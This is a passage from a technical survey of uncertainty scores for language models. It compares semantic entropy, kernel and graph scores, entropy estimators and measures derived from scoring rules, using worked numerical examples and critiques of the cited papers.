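| Semantic entropy | Token probabilities; text alone for the discrete version | Several | Entailment model |
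| Laplacian scores, kernel language entropy | Text | Several | Entailment model |
| Embedding Graph Kernel Entropy | Text | Several | Embedding model |
| EigenScore | Hidden states | Several | None |
| Trained probe | Hidden states | One | Marked answers |
| SAR, token version | Probabilities of the generated tokens | One | Sentence-similarity model |
| Kernel Token Contradiction | Next-token distributions | One | Wikipedia counts |
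| P(True) | Probability of one reply token | Several | Marked examples, optional |
| Verbal confidence | Text | One | None |

### Four kinds of argument

There are four kinds of argument for these scores: an example where an older score gives a wrong result, a formula borrowed from another field, a mathematical property of the new score, and a higher AUROC. Many papers use several.

The Paris example shows that entropy over wordings can be high even when the model keeps giving the same answer, but not how often this happens. Semantic entropy also causes some failures of its own. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, a model sometimes answered with the year 1998 and sometimes with 1 October 1998. The entailment check put these answers in different groups, so semantic entropy wrongly flagged a confabulation where plain entropy did not.

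Duan and colleagues provide stronger evidence than a single example. They measured relevance and uncertainty for every token in a model's answers to a whole dataset, and found that tokens of low relevance held most of the total uncertainty. But they summed the uncertainty at each level of relevance instead of averaging it, so part of the effect comes from most tokens having low relevance. The finding supports the claim that irrelevant tokens can dominate an unweighted sum, but not that a typical irrelevant token is more uncertain than a relevant one.

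When an uncertainty score borrows a formula, the theorems behind that formula are guaranteed to hold only if the sampled answers meet their conditions. Chen and colleagues justify EigenScore by the fact that the entropy of a Gaussian distribution depends on the log-determinant of its covariance matrix. That matrix describes how the thousands of coordinates in the hidden vector vary together. Ten answers are far too few to estimate it or to check that the distribution is Gaussian, and EigenScore uses the ten-by-ten matrix between answers instead.

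Kernel language entropy has a similar problem. Nikitin and colleagues cite the theorem that von Neumann entropy is zero for a matrix with a single non-zero entry, and conclude that a model giving only one answer gets a score of zero. That works if identical answers are merged first. If ten identical answers enter the network as separate points, with all weights equal to 1 and $t = 0.3$, the scaled kernel has one eigenvalue of 0.69 and nine of 0.034, and the entropy is 1.30. Ten unrelated answers give 2.30. The score still ranks the two cases correctly, but it is not zero when the model is perfectly consistent, so its value can't be read as an amount of uncertainty the way the entropy of the Paris example can.

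Nikitin and colleagues prove that their score can distinguish cases that semantic entropy can't. These extra distinctions help only if they correspond to differences in correctness, which no theorem about the formula can show. For example, adding the number of commas in the answers to semantic entropy could also distinguish more cases, even if comma counts were unrelated to correctness.

*An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) treats the model's weights as uncertain and estimates how much the probability of an answer would vary with them. To a first approximation, the variance is $g^{\top} C g$, where $g$ is the gradient of that probability with respect to the weights and $C$ is the covariance matrix of the weights. For a large model, $C$ is enormous and unknown, so the derivation assumes that every weight is equally uncertain and varies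 independently. $C$ is then a multiple of the identity matrix, and the variance is proportional to $\lVert g\rVert^2$, which takes a single backward pass to compute. For answers of several tokens, the derivation also replaces the probability of the whole answer with the average probability of its tokens, because the probability of the whole answer shrinks with length. Deriving the score this way makes both simplifications explicit, so readers can question them.

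Of the four arguments, only a better AUROC involves answers marked right or wrong, so it is the only direct evidence that a score tracks correctness. In 2024, for example, Farquhar and colleagues reported an AUROC of 0.790 for semantic entropy and 0.691 for plain entropy, averaged over 30 combinations of model and dataset. Such a result may not hold for other models, questions or correctness functions. Agnimo and colleagues found that the ranking of their 46 scores changed substantially between settings, although some poor scores stayed near the bottom.

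A higher AUROC also doesn't confirm the argument for a score. Sankalpana and colleagues report the highest average AUROC in their comparison, 0.793, but their method and semantic entropy were largely tied in individual settings. This is reasonable evidence that embeddings can replace an entailment model, but much weaker evidence that degrees of similarity matter, because the best bandwidth nearly eliminated them. Trying several formulas or settings also raises the best AUROC by chance, unless the researchers choose among them using separate questions.

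## Which of the new scores are known measures under another name?

If any two sampled answers either mean the same thing or don't, with no degrees of similarity, the answers fall into separate groups, and a score can depend only on the sizes of those groups. Most of the graph and kernel scores then become measures that ecologists have long used to describe the mix of species in a sample.

If ten sampled answers to a question split six, three and one across three meanings, the shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Four measures of their spread are easy to compute by hand.

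- The number of meanings is 3.
- Discrete semantic entropy is $-(0.6\log 0.6 + 0.3\log 0.3 + 0.1\log 0.1) = 0.898$ nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms.
- The degree-matrix score is one minus the average of all 100 pairwise similarities, including each answer's similarity to itself. Of those pairs, $36 + 9 + 1 = 46$ match, so the score is 0.54. The Gini index is $1 - (0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01)$, which is the same calculation.
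- One minus the largest share is 0.4.

Compare a question on which the answers split evenly between two meanings.

| Measure | Shares 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | Shares 0.5, 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of meanings | 3 | 2 |
| Discrete semantic entropy | 0.898 | 0.693 |
| Degree-matrix score (Gini index) | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| One minus the largest share | 0.4 | 0.5 |

The three-way question is more uncertain according to the count, the entropy and the Gini index, but less uncertain according to one minus the largest share, because that measure ignores how the minority answers are split.

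All four belong to a family that the mathematician Alfréd Rényi described in 1961. The Rényi entropy of order $\alpha$ is

$$H_\alpha = \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\log\sum_j p_j^{\alpha}.$$

Rényi entropy of order 0 is the logarithm of the number of meanings, and its limit at order 1 is Shannon entropy. Order 2 is $-\log(1 - \text{Gini})$, so it ranks questions exactly as the Gini index does. The limit at infinity depends only on the largest share. Lower orders give rare meanings more weight, so the order can change which question ranks as more uncertain. The three-way question scores 1.099 at order 0, 0.898 at order 1, 0.777 at order 2 and 0.511 at infinity, while the even split scores 0.693 at every order. The three-way question therefore ranks as more uncertain up to an order a little above 3, and the even split does beyond it.

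The same quantities have other names too. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) mentions "informational energy" and "nonextensive entropy" as alternatives to Shannon entropy. Informational energy is the sum of squared shares, here 0.46, and nonextensive entropy of order 2 is the Gini index again. *Semantic Self-Distillation for Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) explicitly uses order-2 entropy. Its method predicts a mixture of Gaussians as a smooth density over possible meanings. The order-2 entropy of such a mixture has an exact formula, while its Shannon entropy generally does not.

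### Graph scores as averages over answers

The reductions are easier to follow from the degrees $d_i$, which include each answer's similarity to itself. In clean groups $d_i$ is the size of the answer's group, so with $m$ answers $s_i = d_i/m$ is the share of its meaning. Averaging over the ten answers,

$$\text{mean of } \frac{1}{s_i} = 3, \qquad \text{mean of } -\log s_i = 0.898, \qquad \text{mean of } (1 - s_i) = 0.54.$$

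The count, the entropy and the Gini index are three averages of the same ten numbers.

When the groups are clean, the Laplacian eigenvalue score equals the number of groups. The matrix $D^{-1/2}WD^{-1/2}$ then has one block per group, and every entry in a block of size $n$ is $1/n$, so each block has one eigenvalue of 1 and the rest are 0. The Laplacian is the identity minus this matrix, so it has one eigenvalue of 0 for each group and its other eigenvalues are 1. Adding up $\max(0, 1-\lambda_k)$ therefore counts each group once, which gives 3 here.

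With graded similarities, Lin and colleagues' Laplacian score and degree-matrix score still summarise the same degrees $d_i$ if each answer has similarity 1 to itself and the similarity matrix has no negative eigenvalues. The Laplacian score then equals the sum of $1/d_i$, while the degree-matrix score uses the average of the $d_i$.

Eccentricity also reduces to the count of groups if it uses one eigenvector per group. The eigenvectors place each answer in a group of size $n$ at a distance $1/\sqrt{n}$ along that group's axis. The squared distances from the centre sum to the number of groups minus one, and the score is the square root of that sum, which is $\sqrt{2}$ for the ten answers. For a single answer the squared distance is $1/n - 1/m$, where $m$ is the total number of answers, so it ranks answers by group size, as the degree does.

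This may be why Lin and colleagues found that the three graph scores performed similarly, and that the choice of similarity measure mattered more than the choice of score. On trivia questions answered by LLaMA, they measured average accuracy while rejecting more and more of the most uncertain questions. The Laplacian score reached 85.0, eccentricity 84.7 and the degree-matrix score 85.3, compared with 78.8 for the plain count of meanings and 61.2 for random rejection. If the answers had fallen into clean groups, the count and the Laplacian score would have tied, so the six-point gap comes from how they treat similarity. The Laplacian score keeps the entailment probabilities, while the count merges two answers whenever entailment is more likely than contradiction in both directions.

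### Kernel language entropy and its scaling

Nikitin and colleagues prove that, for any grouping of answers, some kernel has a von Neumann entropy equal to semantic entropy. In the kernel they construct, every entry within a group of $n$ answers with total probability $p$ is $p/n$, and every entry between groups is zero. Each group then contributes one non-zero eigenvalue, equal to $p$, so the entropy of the eigenvalues equals the entropy of the group probabilities.

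The theorem doesn't show that the heat kernel, which did best in the paper's experiments, takes this form. It can, if the diffusion time $t$ is long and the scaling is right. Heat placed on one answer spreads evenly through its group and never reaches another group, so within a group of size $n$ every entry of $e^{-tL}$ approaches $1/n$. The diagonal of each of the three blocks then sums to 1, and the diagonal of the whole matrix sums to 3. The method needs a matrix whose diagonal sums to 1, and there are two natural ways to get one.

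- Dividing the whole matrix by 3 leaves three eigenvalues of 1/3. The entropy is $\log 3 = 1.099$, the logarithm of the number of groups, and the group sizes have dropped out.
- Rescaling so that every diagonal entry equals 1/10 makes every entry within a group 1/10. The eigenvalues are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the entropy is 0.898, which is discrete semantic entropy.

Nikitin and colleagues give a formula that equalises the diagonal,

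$$K(x,y) \leftarrow \frac{K(x,y)}{m\sqrt{K(x,x)\,K(y,y)}},$$

and in the long-diffusion limit it produces exactly the kernel in their proof, with each group's probability set to its share of the samples. But their definition asks only for a positive semidefinite matrix whose diagonal sums to one, and the matrix divided by 3 meets it too. Two programs could follow the definition faithfully and compute different measures. Shares of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 have less entropy than an even split (0.639 against 0.693) but more groups, so the two programs would also rank some questions in opposite orders.

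The default diffusion time, $t = 0.3$, is well short of the limit. With weights of 1 inside groups, the ten answers then score 2.05, not far below the 2.30 of ten unrelated answers. Nikitin and colleagues instead give a weight of 2 to pairs of answers that entail each other, which doubles the speed of diffusion and lowers the score to 1.45. They also give a weight of 1 to pairs that the entailment model labels neutral in both directions. These pairs link different groups, and after a long time heat spreads evenly over all the linked answers. If every answer is linked, the entropy falls to zero, however varied the answers are. The method therefore reduces to semantic entropy only if answers with different meanings contradict each other, which answers such as "Olympia" and "Greece" do not. Nikitin and colleagues advise against diffusion times long enough to make the entropy collapse in this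 way.

### Distance from uniform, and a Gaussian entropy

Self-certainty works on next-token probabilities, and its ancestor is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, the divergence of the model's distribution $p$ from the uniform one is

$$\sum_j p_j\log(Vp_j) = \log V - H(p),$$

which is Shannon entropy turned upside down. *Adaptive Retrieval Without Self-Knowledge?* (2025) lists a score called Rényi negentropy that does the same with a Rényi divergence, and $\log V$ minus the Rényi entropy is again all there is to it. The list also includes the Fisher–Rao distance, a measure from the geometry of probability distributions. Measured from the uniform distribution, it depends on $p$ only through $\sum_j\sqrt{p_j}$, so it ranks distributions exactly as Rényi entropy of order one half does.

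Self-certainty takes the divergence in the other direction, weighting every token equally. It is the extra penalty under the log scoring rule for forecasting $p$ when all tokens are equally likely. This is a known quantity, but it isn't entropy. For three options with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, it is 0.24. For 0.5, 0.5 and 0, it is infinite, because the forecast gives zero probability to an option that would occur a third of the time. Softmax never gives an exact zero, but tokens with probabilities near zero dominate the score for the same reason.

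EigenScore, the hidden-state score of Chen and colleagues, is the entropy of a Gaussian distribution up to constants. A Gaussian in $d$ dimensions with covariance $\Sigma$ has entropy $\tfrac12\log\det\Sigma + \tfrac d2\log(2\pi e)$. A standard identity for determinants connects this to EigenScore's matrix between the $m$ answers. If the columns of $Z$ are the centred hidden vectors and $\varepsilon = 0.001$ is the number added to the diagonal,

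$$\det(ZZ^\top + \varepsilon I_d) = \varepsilon^{\,d-m}\det(Z^\top Z + \varepsilon I_m).$$

The average log-eigenvalue of the small matrix therefore determines the entropy of a Gaussian with covariance $ZZ^\top + \varepsilon I_d$. This relation is exact, but with ten answers and thousands of coordinates, nearly every direction of that Gaussian has a variance of 0.001, which comes entirely from the $\varepsilon I_d$ term.

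The entropy of a continuous distribution also depends on the units. Doubling every hidden vector leaves the answers unchanged but raises the logarithm of each large eigenvalue by almost $\log 4 = 1.39$. *CoMet* (2026), a paper on uncertainty in models that also process images, makes the general objection that any continuous representation of open-ended answers is largely arbitrary, and this kind of entropy changes with the representation. EigenScore values from different models or layers therefore can't be compared.

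### What does not reduce

When similarities can fall between 0 and 1, the shares of the meanings are no longer enough to determine the graph and kernel scores. The degree-matrix score is still a known measure, Rao's quadratic entropy, which is the average difference between two randomly drawn individuals. Ecologists use it when some species are more alike than others. This equivalence doesn't show that the similarities are right, because they are inputs to the formula and come from an entailment model or an embedding model.

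Hidden-state scores use information that isn't in the text of the answers, so they can't be computed from the groups of answers, even when the formula applied to the hidden states is an old one. A trained probe's output also depends on the labeled answers used to fit it.

Scores with no algebraic link can still be near-duplicates in practice. Agnimo and colleagues used Spearman correlation to compare how different scores ranked the same responses. This correlation is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. The probability of the whole answer correlated at 0.78 or more with two scores that add an entailment check or a comparison between samples. A score computed from attention weights correlated at 0.61 with the number of tokens in the response.

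Some of the scores do measure different things. Bakman and colleagues combined 19 scores in a linear model fitted to 100 marked answers. On trivia questions put to Llama-3-8B, the combination reached 0.82 and the best single score reached 0.78, on a scale where random rejection of answers scores 0 and perfect rejection scores 1. If all 19 had ranked the answers alike, combining them would have gained almost nothing.

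### Entropy from ten samples is too low

Discrete semantic entropy is what statisticians call a plug-in estimate of entropy. It uses each meaning's share of the sampled answers in place of its true probability. The estimate is too low on average, because meanings that the sample missed contribute nothing. If the true probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, ten draws miss the rarest meaning 35 per cent of the time, and the estimate averages 0.785, while the true entropy is 0.898. The shortfall can be far larger. Fifty equally likely meanings have an entropy of 3.91, but an estimate from ten answers can never exceed $\log 10 = 2.30$.

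Shannon entropy is vulnerable because it depends heavily on rare outcomes. *CoMet* gives a continuous example that carries over to meanings. If one meaning has probability 0.9 and $K$ others share the remaining 0.1 equally, Shannon entropy is $0.325 + 0.1\log K$, which grows without limit as $K$ increases, while the Gini index never exceeds 0.19.

The Gini index is also easy to correct. For any distribution, its plug-in estimate averages $1 - 1/m$ times the true value, and leaving out the pairs that compare an answer with itself removes this bias. Of the 90 remaining pairs in the example, 54 differ, which gives 0.60. The same correction works for the degree-matrix score with clean groups. Shannon entropy has no unbiased estimator in general, as McCabe and Huang (2026) note in *SENECA*, so researchers have to look for estimators that reduce the bias without varying too much from sample to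 sample.

McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, took their correction from ecology, where the question is how many species a survey has missed. The key quantity is the number of meanings that appear exactly once, $f_1$. Alan Turing and I. J. Good estimated the total probability of everything unseen as $f_1/n$, where $n$ is the sample size. One of the ten answers is alone in its group, so the estimate is 0.1. An estimator by Chao and Shen then shrinks the observed shares by that amount, to 0.54, 0.27 and 0.09, and divides each entropy term by the chance that a sample of ten would contain such a meaning at all:

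$$\hat H = -\sum_i \frac{\tilde p_i\log\tilde p_i}{1-(1-\tilde p_i)^n}.$$

For the ten answers this gives 1.06.

The Good–Turing estimate breaks down when all the answers differ, which is when the model looks least sure, because it then puts the unseen probability at 1. McCabe and colleagues convert the estimate into a number of meanings, $kn/(n-f_1)$, where $k$ is the number of meanings observed. This gives 3.33 in the example. They then take the larger of this number and the Laplacian score, or use the Laplacian score alone when every answer is different. The conversion assumes that the fraction of meanings seen equals the fraction of probability seen. Unseen meanings tend to be rare, so the count is probably still too low.

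Tests of this hybrid covered five models of 3.8 to 12 billion parameters and four sets of questions, with ten samples per question. The true entropy is unknown, so the tests used semantic entropy computed from 100 samples and token probabilities as a stand-in. The hybrid had the lowest mean squared error in all 20 combinations of model and question set. For Mistral on biomedical questions, the error was 2.04 for the plug-in estimate, 1.31 for Chao–Shen and 0.73 for the hybrid. A mean squared error of 0.73 is still a typical error of about 0.85 nats, nearly the entire entropy of the ten-answer example. The tests also assumed that the answers were grouped correctly. If the entailment model splits paraphrases into separate groups, the entropy estimate is too high, and a correction for missing meanings raises it further.

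SENECA replaces the Good–Turing estimate with a self-consistent one. It assumes a total probability $M$ for the unseen meanings, multiplies the observed shares by $1 - M$, and spreads $M$ evenly over an estimated number of unseen meanings. It then computes how much of this distribution's probability a sample of $n$ answers would miss on average. The estimate is the value of $M$ for which this result equals $M$. For the ten answers, assuming one unseen meaning, $M$ is 0.08 and the corrected entropy is 1.05. The procedure also works when every answer is different.

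McCabe and Huang simulated ten draws from each of 72 distributions whose true entropy was known, and repeated each simulation 1,000 times. The distributions came from eight families and had between 2 and 50 categories. For uniform distributions with more than ten categories, the root-mean-squared error was 1.39 for the plug-in estimate, 0.73 for Chao–Shen and 0.49 for SENECA. SENECA had the lowest average error in every family when there were more than ten categories. With ten or fewer, the differences were small, and an older method, the James–Stein estimator, did slightly better in several families.

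More accurate entropy estimates helped much less with detecting wrong answers. McCabe and Huang tested the estimators on five models and six sets of questions. SENECA, James–Stein, Chao–Shen and two others all had a higher average AUROC than semantic entropy, but their averages differed by at most 0.00055. Yet in the uniform simulations with more than ten categories, James–Stein had an error of 1.35, almost three times SENECA's.

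If only group sizes matter, ten answers can be grouped in just 42 ways. Each of these estimators assigns a number to each of the 42 patterns, and AUROC depends only on the order of those numbers. A correction can move all of them closer to the true values while barely changing their order, and it can never separate two questions with the same pattern. The three best scores in the comparison were the Laplacian score, the hybrid entropy and a version of SENECA that uses the Laplacian score to estimate the number of meanings. All three use the entailment probabilities that grouping discards. This suggests that the extra information helped more than the better estimate of entropy, although kernel language entropy also uses information beyond the groups and ranked lower.

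### What a reduction proves

When a new score equals an older measure, anything proved about the older measure also applies to the new score. The degree-matrix score therefore has an unbiased estimator for clean groups, and it can be read as the lowest Brier penalty a forecaster could expect if the shares were the true probabilities. Scores that equal Shannon entropy follow its chain rule, so the entropy of a sequence is the sum of the entropies of its steps, each given what came before. Oh and colleagues use this rule to write the uncertainty of an agent (a model that carries out a task over many turns) as a sum over its own actions and the replies it gets from users and software.

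None of these theorems refers to the correct answer. In the ten-answer example, the entropy is 0.898 whether the six matching answers are right, the single odd one is right, or none of the ten is right.

A score can be based on a known measure and still predict failure poorly, as Oh and colleagues' own test shows. They had GPT-4.1 and Kimi-K2.5 act as customer-service agents in simulated retail and telecom tasks, and averaged the token entropy over each agent's turns. This average predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.58 and 0.61 for GPT-4.1 and of 0.47 and 0.66 for Kimi-K2.5, where 0.5 is chance. It left out the uncertainty in the users' and software's replies. The full sum includes that uncertainty and might do better, but the chain rule gives no reason to expect this.

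## Does deriving a score from a scoring rule show that it works?

Researchers use proper scoring rules both to build uncertainty scores and to grade them. To build a score, they calculate a rule's generalised entropy for the model's own distribution over answers, without checking which answers are right. Grading requires a set of answers marked right or wrong, and a confidence for each. A score derived from a proper rule can therefore still do badly when graded by one.

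Deriving an uncertainty score from a strictly proper scoring rule does not guarantee that the score is useful. Suppose we add a fixed penalty of 0.8 to the Brier score whenever the answer is right, whatever the stated confidence. The forecaster can't influence the penalty, so reporting its true confidence is still its only best strategy, and the rule remains strictly proper. For a confidence $r$, the rule's generalised entropy is $r(1-r) + 0.8r$, which is 0.65 at a confidence of 0.5 and 0.81 at 0.9. Used as an uncertainty score, this entropy would rate a model as less sure at 0.9 than at 0.5, even though its derivation is as valid as that of Shannon entropy.

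### From an expected penalty to greedy decoding

Aichberger, Schweighofer and Hochreiter (2024), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs*, derive a score for language models that needs only one generated answer. They start from the expected penalty $L(p, q)$ for a forecast $p$ when outcomes follow $q$, and make two assumptions to specify $p$ and $q$.

- The outcomes are answers drawn from the language model itself. Its distribution is $p_w$, where $w$ stands for the model's weights.
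- The true distribution is unknown, so they consider the distributions $p_{\tilde w}$ that models with other weights $\tilde w$ would give. They average over these, weighted by how plausible each set of weights is given the training data.

The expected penalty then splits into entropy and divergence as before:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\tilde w}\big[L(p_{\tilde w}, p_w)\big] = \underbrace{H(p_w)}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\tilde w}\big[D(p_{\tilde w}, p_w)\big]}_{\text{epistemic}}.$$

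This reverses the usual roles in grading, with the possible truths treated as the forecast and the model's own answers as the outcomes.

Estimating the divergence would mean averaging over possible settings of billions of weights, so Aichberger and colleagues drop it, as earlier work on entropy had done. This leaves only $H(p_w)$, which depends on the scoring rule. The log score gives predictive entropy, and the zero-one score gives $1 - \max_y p_w(y)$, one minus the probability of the model's most likely answer. Other researchers had already used this maximum sequence probability as a baseline, but without deriving it from a scoring rule.

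The same rule can also be applied with either wordings or meanings as the outcomes. For the model that answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1, the choices together give six different scores.

| Rule | Over wordings | Over meanings |
|---|---|---|
| Log (Shannon entropy) | 0.94 | 0.33 |
| Brier (Gini index) | 0.58 | 0.18 |
| Zero-one (one minus the largest probability) | 0.5 | 0.1 |

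Aichberger and colleagues chose to apply the zero-one score to wordings rather than meanings. They leave the version for meanings to future work because it would require sampling several answers, which would lose the savings in computation.

Two more steps lead to the final score. They replace $1 - \max_y p_w(y)$ with $-\log \max_y p_w(y)$, which is easier to compute with very small probabilities and ranks questions in the same order. The result is no longer an expected penalty under the zero-one score, which can't exceed 1. It is the Rényi entropy of order infinity. Finding the most likely answer exactly would still mean searching all possible sequences, so they approximate it by greedy decoding, which takes the most likely token at every step:

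$$\text{G-NLL} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \max_{y_t} p_w(y_t \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

Greedy decoding can miss the most likely answer. Suppose the first token is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4, and the best continuation has probability 0.5 after A and 0.9 after B. Greedy decoding picks A and finds an answer with probability 0.30, although the best answer starting with B has probability 0.36. G-NLL is therefore 1.20 instead of 1.02. In simulations with vocabularies of 20 or 100 tokens and answers of two to four tokens, greedy decoding found the most likely sequence in every setting but one. Real vocabularies have over a hundred thousand tokens, and real answers are usually longer.

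Aichberger and colleagues also argue that the largest probability is easier to estimate than the entropy. Suppose the answers that are nearly as likely as the best one together hold 30 per cent of the probability. Ten random samples will then include at least one of these answers 97 per cent of the time. An entropy estimate also has to account for rare answers, which ten samples mostly miss. The advantage shrinks for long answers, because the most likely wordings may hold only a tiny share of the probability. If that share is 0.1 per cent, it takes about 3,000 samples to have a 95 per cent chance of finding one of them. Greedy decoding avoids the sampling, but it isn't guaranteed to find one either. Ease of estimation is a good practical argument for G-NLL, but it would apply even if nobody had connected the largest probability to a scoring rule.

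### A confident mistake counts as certainty

Every score in the table above is an expected penalty, calculated from the model's own probabilities. Suppose a model gives probability 0.98 to Sydney as the capital of Australia and 0.02 to Canberra, the correct answer. The expected penalty is then far lower than the actual one.

| Rule | Expected under the model | Received |
|---|---|---|
| Log | 0.10 | 3.91 |
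| Brier, summed over both answers | 0.04 | 1.92 |
| Zero-one | 0.02 | 1 |

An uncertainty score is computed from the middle column, so this answer looks nearly certain under all three rules. But the same forecast gets about the worst possible Brier and zero-one scores when it is compared with the actual outcome. Aichberger and colleagues acknowledge that low uncertainty does not guarantee a correct answer, particularly when the training data are consistent but inaccurate.

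Restoring the divergence term might not help here. The term is large when plausible models disagree with the given model, but models trained on the same misconception are likely to share it. Under the zero-one score, the term is zero whenever all the plausible models have the same most likely answer. The derivation also treats the distribution that generated the training text as the truth, but that distribution reflects how often people write a sentence, whether or not it is true.

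### Testing measures against axioms

Some researchers judge uncertainty measures by whether they satisfy axioms, properties that any such measure should arguably have. The debate over these axioms is mostly about classifiers whose predicted probabilities are themselves treated as uncertain. A common way to estimate this uncertainty is to train several models, called an ensemble, and measure how much their forecasts differ. Together, the forecasts form a distribution over probabilities, known as a second-order distribution.

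*Uncertainty Quantification with Proper Scoring Rules* (Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier, 2025) uses any proper scoring rule to define three measures for such a distribution. Total uncertainty is the expected penalty for reporting the average forecast. Aleatoric uncertainty is the average entropy of the separate forecasts. Epistemic uncertainty is the difference between the two, which is how much the forecaster could expect to reduce the penalty by learning which forecast is true. If two equally plausible models put the probability of an outcome at 0.55 and 0.95, the average forecast is 0.75, and the measures are as follows.

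| Rule | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 0.562 | 0.443 | 0.119 |
| Brier, summed over both outcomes | 0.375 | 0.295 | 0.080 |
| Zero-one | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |

Under the zero-one score, epistemic uncertainty is zero because both models favour the same outcome. Under the log score, the epistemic term is mutual information, the most widely used of these measures.

Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, tested mutual information and the matching entropies against a list of axioms. The ones that matter most for the argument are these:

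- Epistemic uncertainty is zero when there is no doubt about the true probability.
- Epistemic and total uncertainty are highest when every probability is equally plausible, which Wimmer and colleagues take to represent complete ignorance.
- Spreading the plausible probabilities further apart, without changing their average, never lowers epistemic or total uncertainty. A strict version of the axiom requires both to rise.
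- Moving all the plausible probabilities by the same amount leaves epistemic uncertainty unchanged.

Mutual information breaks the axiom about complete ignorance. When every probability between 0 and 1 is equally plausible, it is 0.28 bits. It rises to 1 bit, the highest possible value, when someone knows that the probability is either 0 or 1 but doesn't know which. Yet this person knows more than someone who is completely ignorant. Wimmer and colleagues conclude that mutual information measures conflict between hypotheses instead of lack of knowledge.

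It also breaks the axiom about moving the probabilities. If the plausible range is 0.3 to 0.7, mutual information is 0.039 bits, and if the range is 0.45 to 0.85 it is 0.043. (Wimmer and colleagues print 0.08 for the latter, which makes the violation look much larger than it is.)

They also claim, mistakenly, that mutual information breaks the axiom about spreading. Mutual information equals the entropy of the average forecast minus the average entropy of the forecasts. Spreading the forecasts around the same average leaves the first term unchanged and lowers the second, because Shannon entropy is strictly concave. Mutual information therefore rises.

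The strict version of the spreading axiom contradicts the axiom about complete ignorance. Under complete ignorance, the probability p of an outcome is drawn at random between 0 and 1. If we then replace p with 1 with probability p, and with 0 otherwise, the probabilities spread apart but their average stays the same. The result is the case where the outcome is settled but unknown. The strict spreading axiom requires more epistemic uncertainty in this case than under complete ignorance, while the other axiom requires the most under complete ignorance. No measure can satisfy both, so the fact that mutual information violates one of them is weak evidence against it.

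Wimmer and colleagues also ran experiments with image classifiers. Aleatoric uncertainty should not depend on the amount of training data, but in three of four cases its estimate fell as the training set grew. When they shrank the images to three pixels by three, accuracy fell sharply while epistemic uncertainty stayed low in most cases. These results are more worrying for users than a broken axiom, because they show that the measures failed to reflect a real lack of knowledge.

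### Axioms as constraints on the loss

Alamri and colleagues reply that the axioms are constraints on the choice of scoring rule. Once someone has chosen a rule and decided what is uncertain, those choices determine the measures, so axioms can't constrain them further.

The reply works well for the axiom about moving probabilities. Suppose two plausible models give probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6, and another two give 0.8 and 1.0, so the gap is 0.2 in both pairs. Mutual information is 0.029 bits for the first pair and 0.108 for the second, because the log score penalizes errors near certainty more heavily. The corresponding measure for the Brier score is the variance, which is 0.01 for both. This is a reason to use the Brier score if you think equal gaps should count equally, or the log score if you think the difference between 0.8 and certainty matters more.

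No strictly proper scoring rule can satisfy the axiom about complete ignorance. The entropy of every such rule is strictly concave, so the rule assigns more epistemic uncertainty to an outcome that is settled but unknown than to complete ignorance. Alamri and colleagues reject the intuition behind the axiom, arguing that epistemic uncertainty depends on how far the models lie from their average, not on how wide a range they cover.

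Their derivation also starts from outcomes drawn from the model, but it keeps a term for the truth. For a strictly proper rule, they grade the true distribution $p$ as though it were a forecast of the outcomes that a model $q_\theta$ would generate. Averaging over plausible models, whose average forecast is $\bar q$, they obtain

$$\mathbb{E}_\theta\big[L(p, q_\theta)\big] = \underbrace{D(p, \bar q)}_{\text{bias}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\theta\big[D(\bar q, q_\theta)\big]}_{\text{epistemic}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\theta\big[H(q_\theta)\big]}_{\text{aleatoric}}.$$

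Suppose two models give an answer probabilities of 0.85 and 0.95 of being right, and the true probability is 0.7. Under the single-gap Brier score, the terms are:

- Bias: the average forecast is 0.9, so the term is $(0.9 - 0.7)^2 = 0.04$.
- Epistemic: each model is 0.05 from the average, which gives $0.05^2 = 0.0025$.
- Aleatoric: the average of $0.85 \times 0.15$ and $0.95 \times 0.05$ is 0.0875.

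The total is 0.13. If the true probability were 0.3, the bias would be 0.36, but the other two terms would not change. They would still add up to 0.09, the same as for a model that is right nine times out of ten. Only the bias term distinguishes these cases, and nobody can calculate it without information about the truth, so Alamri and colleagues call it an oracle quantity.

Alamri and colleagues disagree with Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman, who argued in a 2026 position paper that bias is part of epistemic uncertainty and that existing estimates are incomplete because they miss it. Alamri and colleagues prefer to call bias external grounding, and don't expect an uncertainty measure to capture it. The disagreement is largely about names. On either view, the error can be large even when the epistemic and aleatoric terms are low.

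Even the line between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty depends on how the models are used. If a developer will deploy one of the two models at random, the 0.0025 is uncertainty about which model will be used. If the developer deploys the average of the two, there is only one forecast, 0.9, and its entropy of 0.09 includes the 0.0025 as aleatoric uncertainty.

Choosing the log score doesn't determine the measure of epistemic uncertainty either. Alamri and colleagues list five proposed measures based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which differ in what they compare and in which direction. For the models that give 0.8 and 1.0, mutual information is 0.108 bits, and an alternative that compares a geometric average with each model gives 0.161 bits. The other three are infinite. Alamri and colleagues prefer mutual information because it follows from their decomposition, but this is a reason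 to prefer it only if one accepts that the decomposition starts from the right risk. Their theorem also requires a strictly proper rule, so it doesn't cover the zero-one score used to derive G-NLL.

### Matching the loss to the task

Hofman and colleagues prove that the scoring rule behind an uncertainty measure should match the task when the task is selective prediction, in which a model may decline to answer its most uncertain cases. The test calculates the average loss with one case accepted, then with two, and so on, and averages the results.

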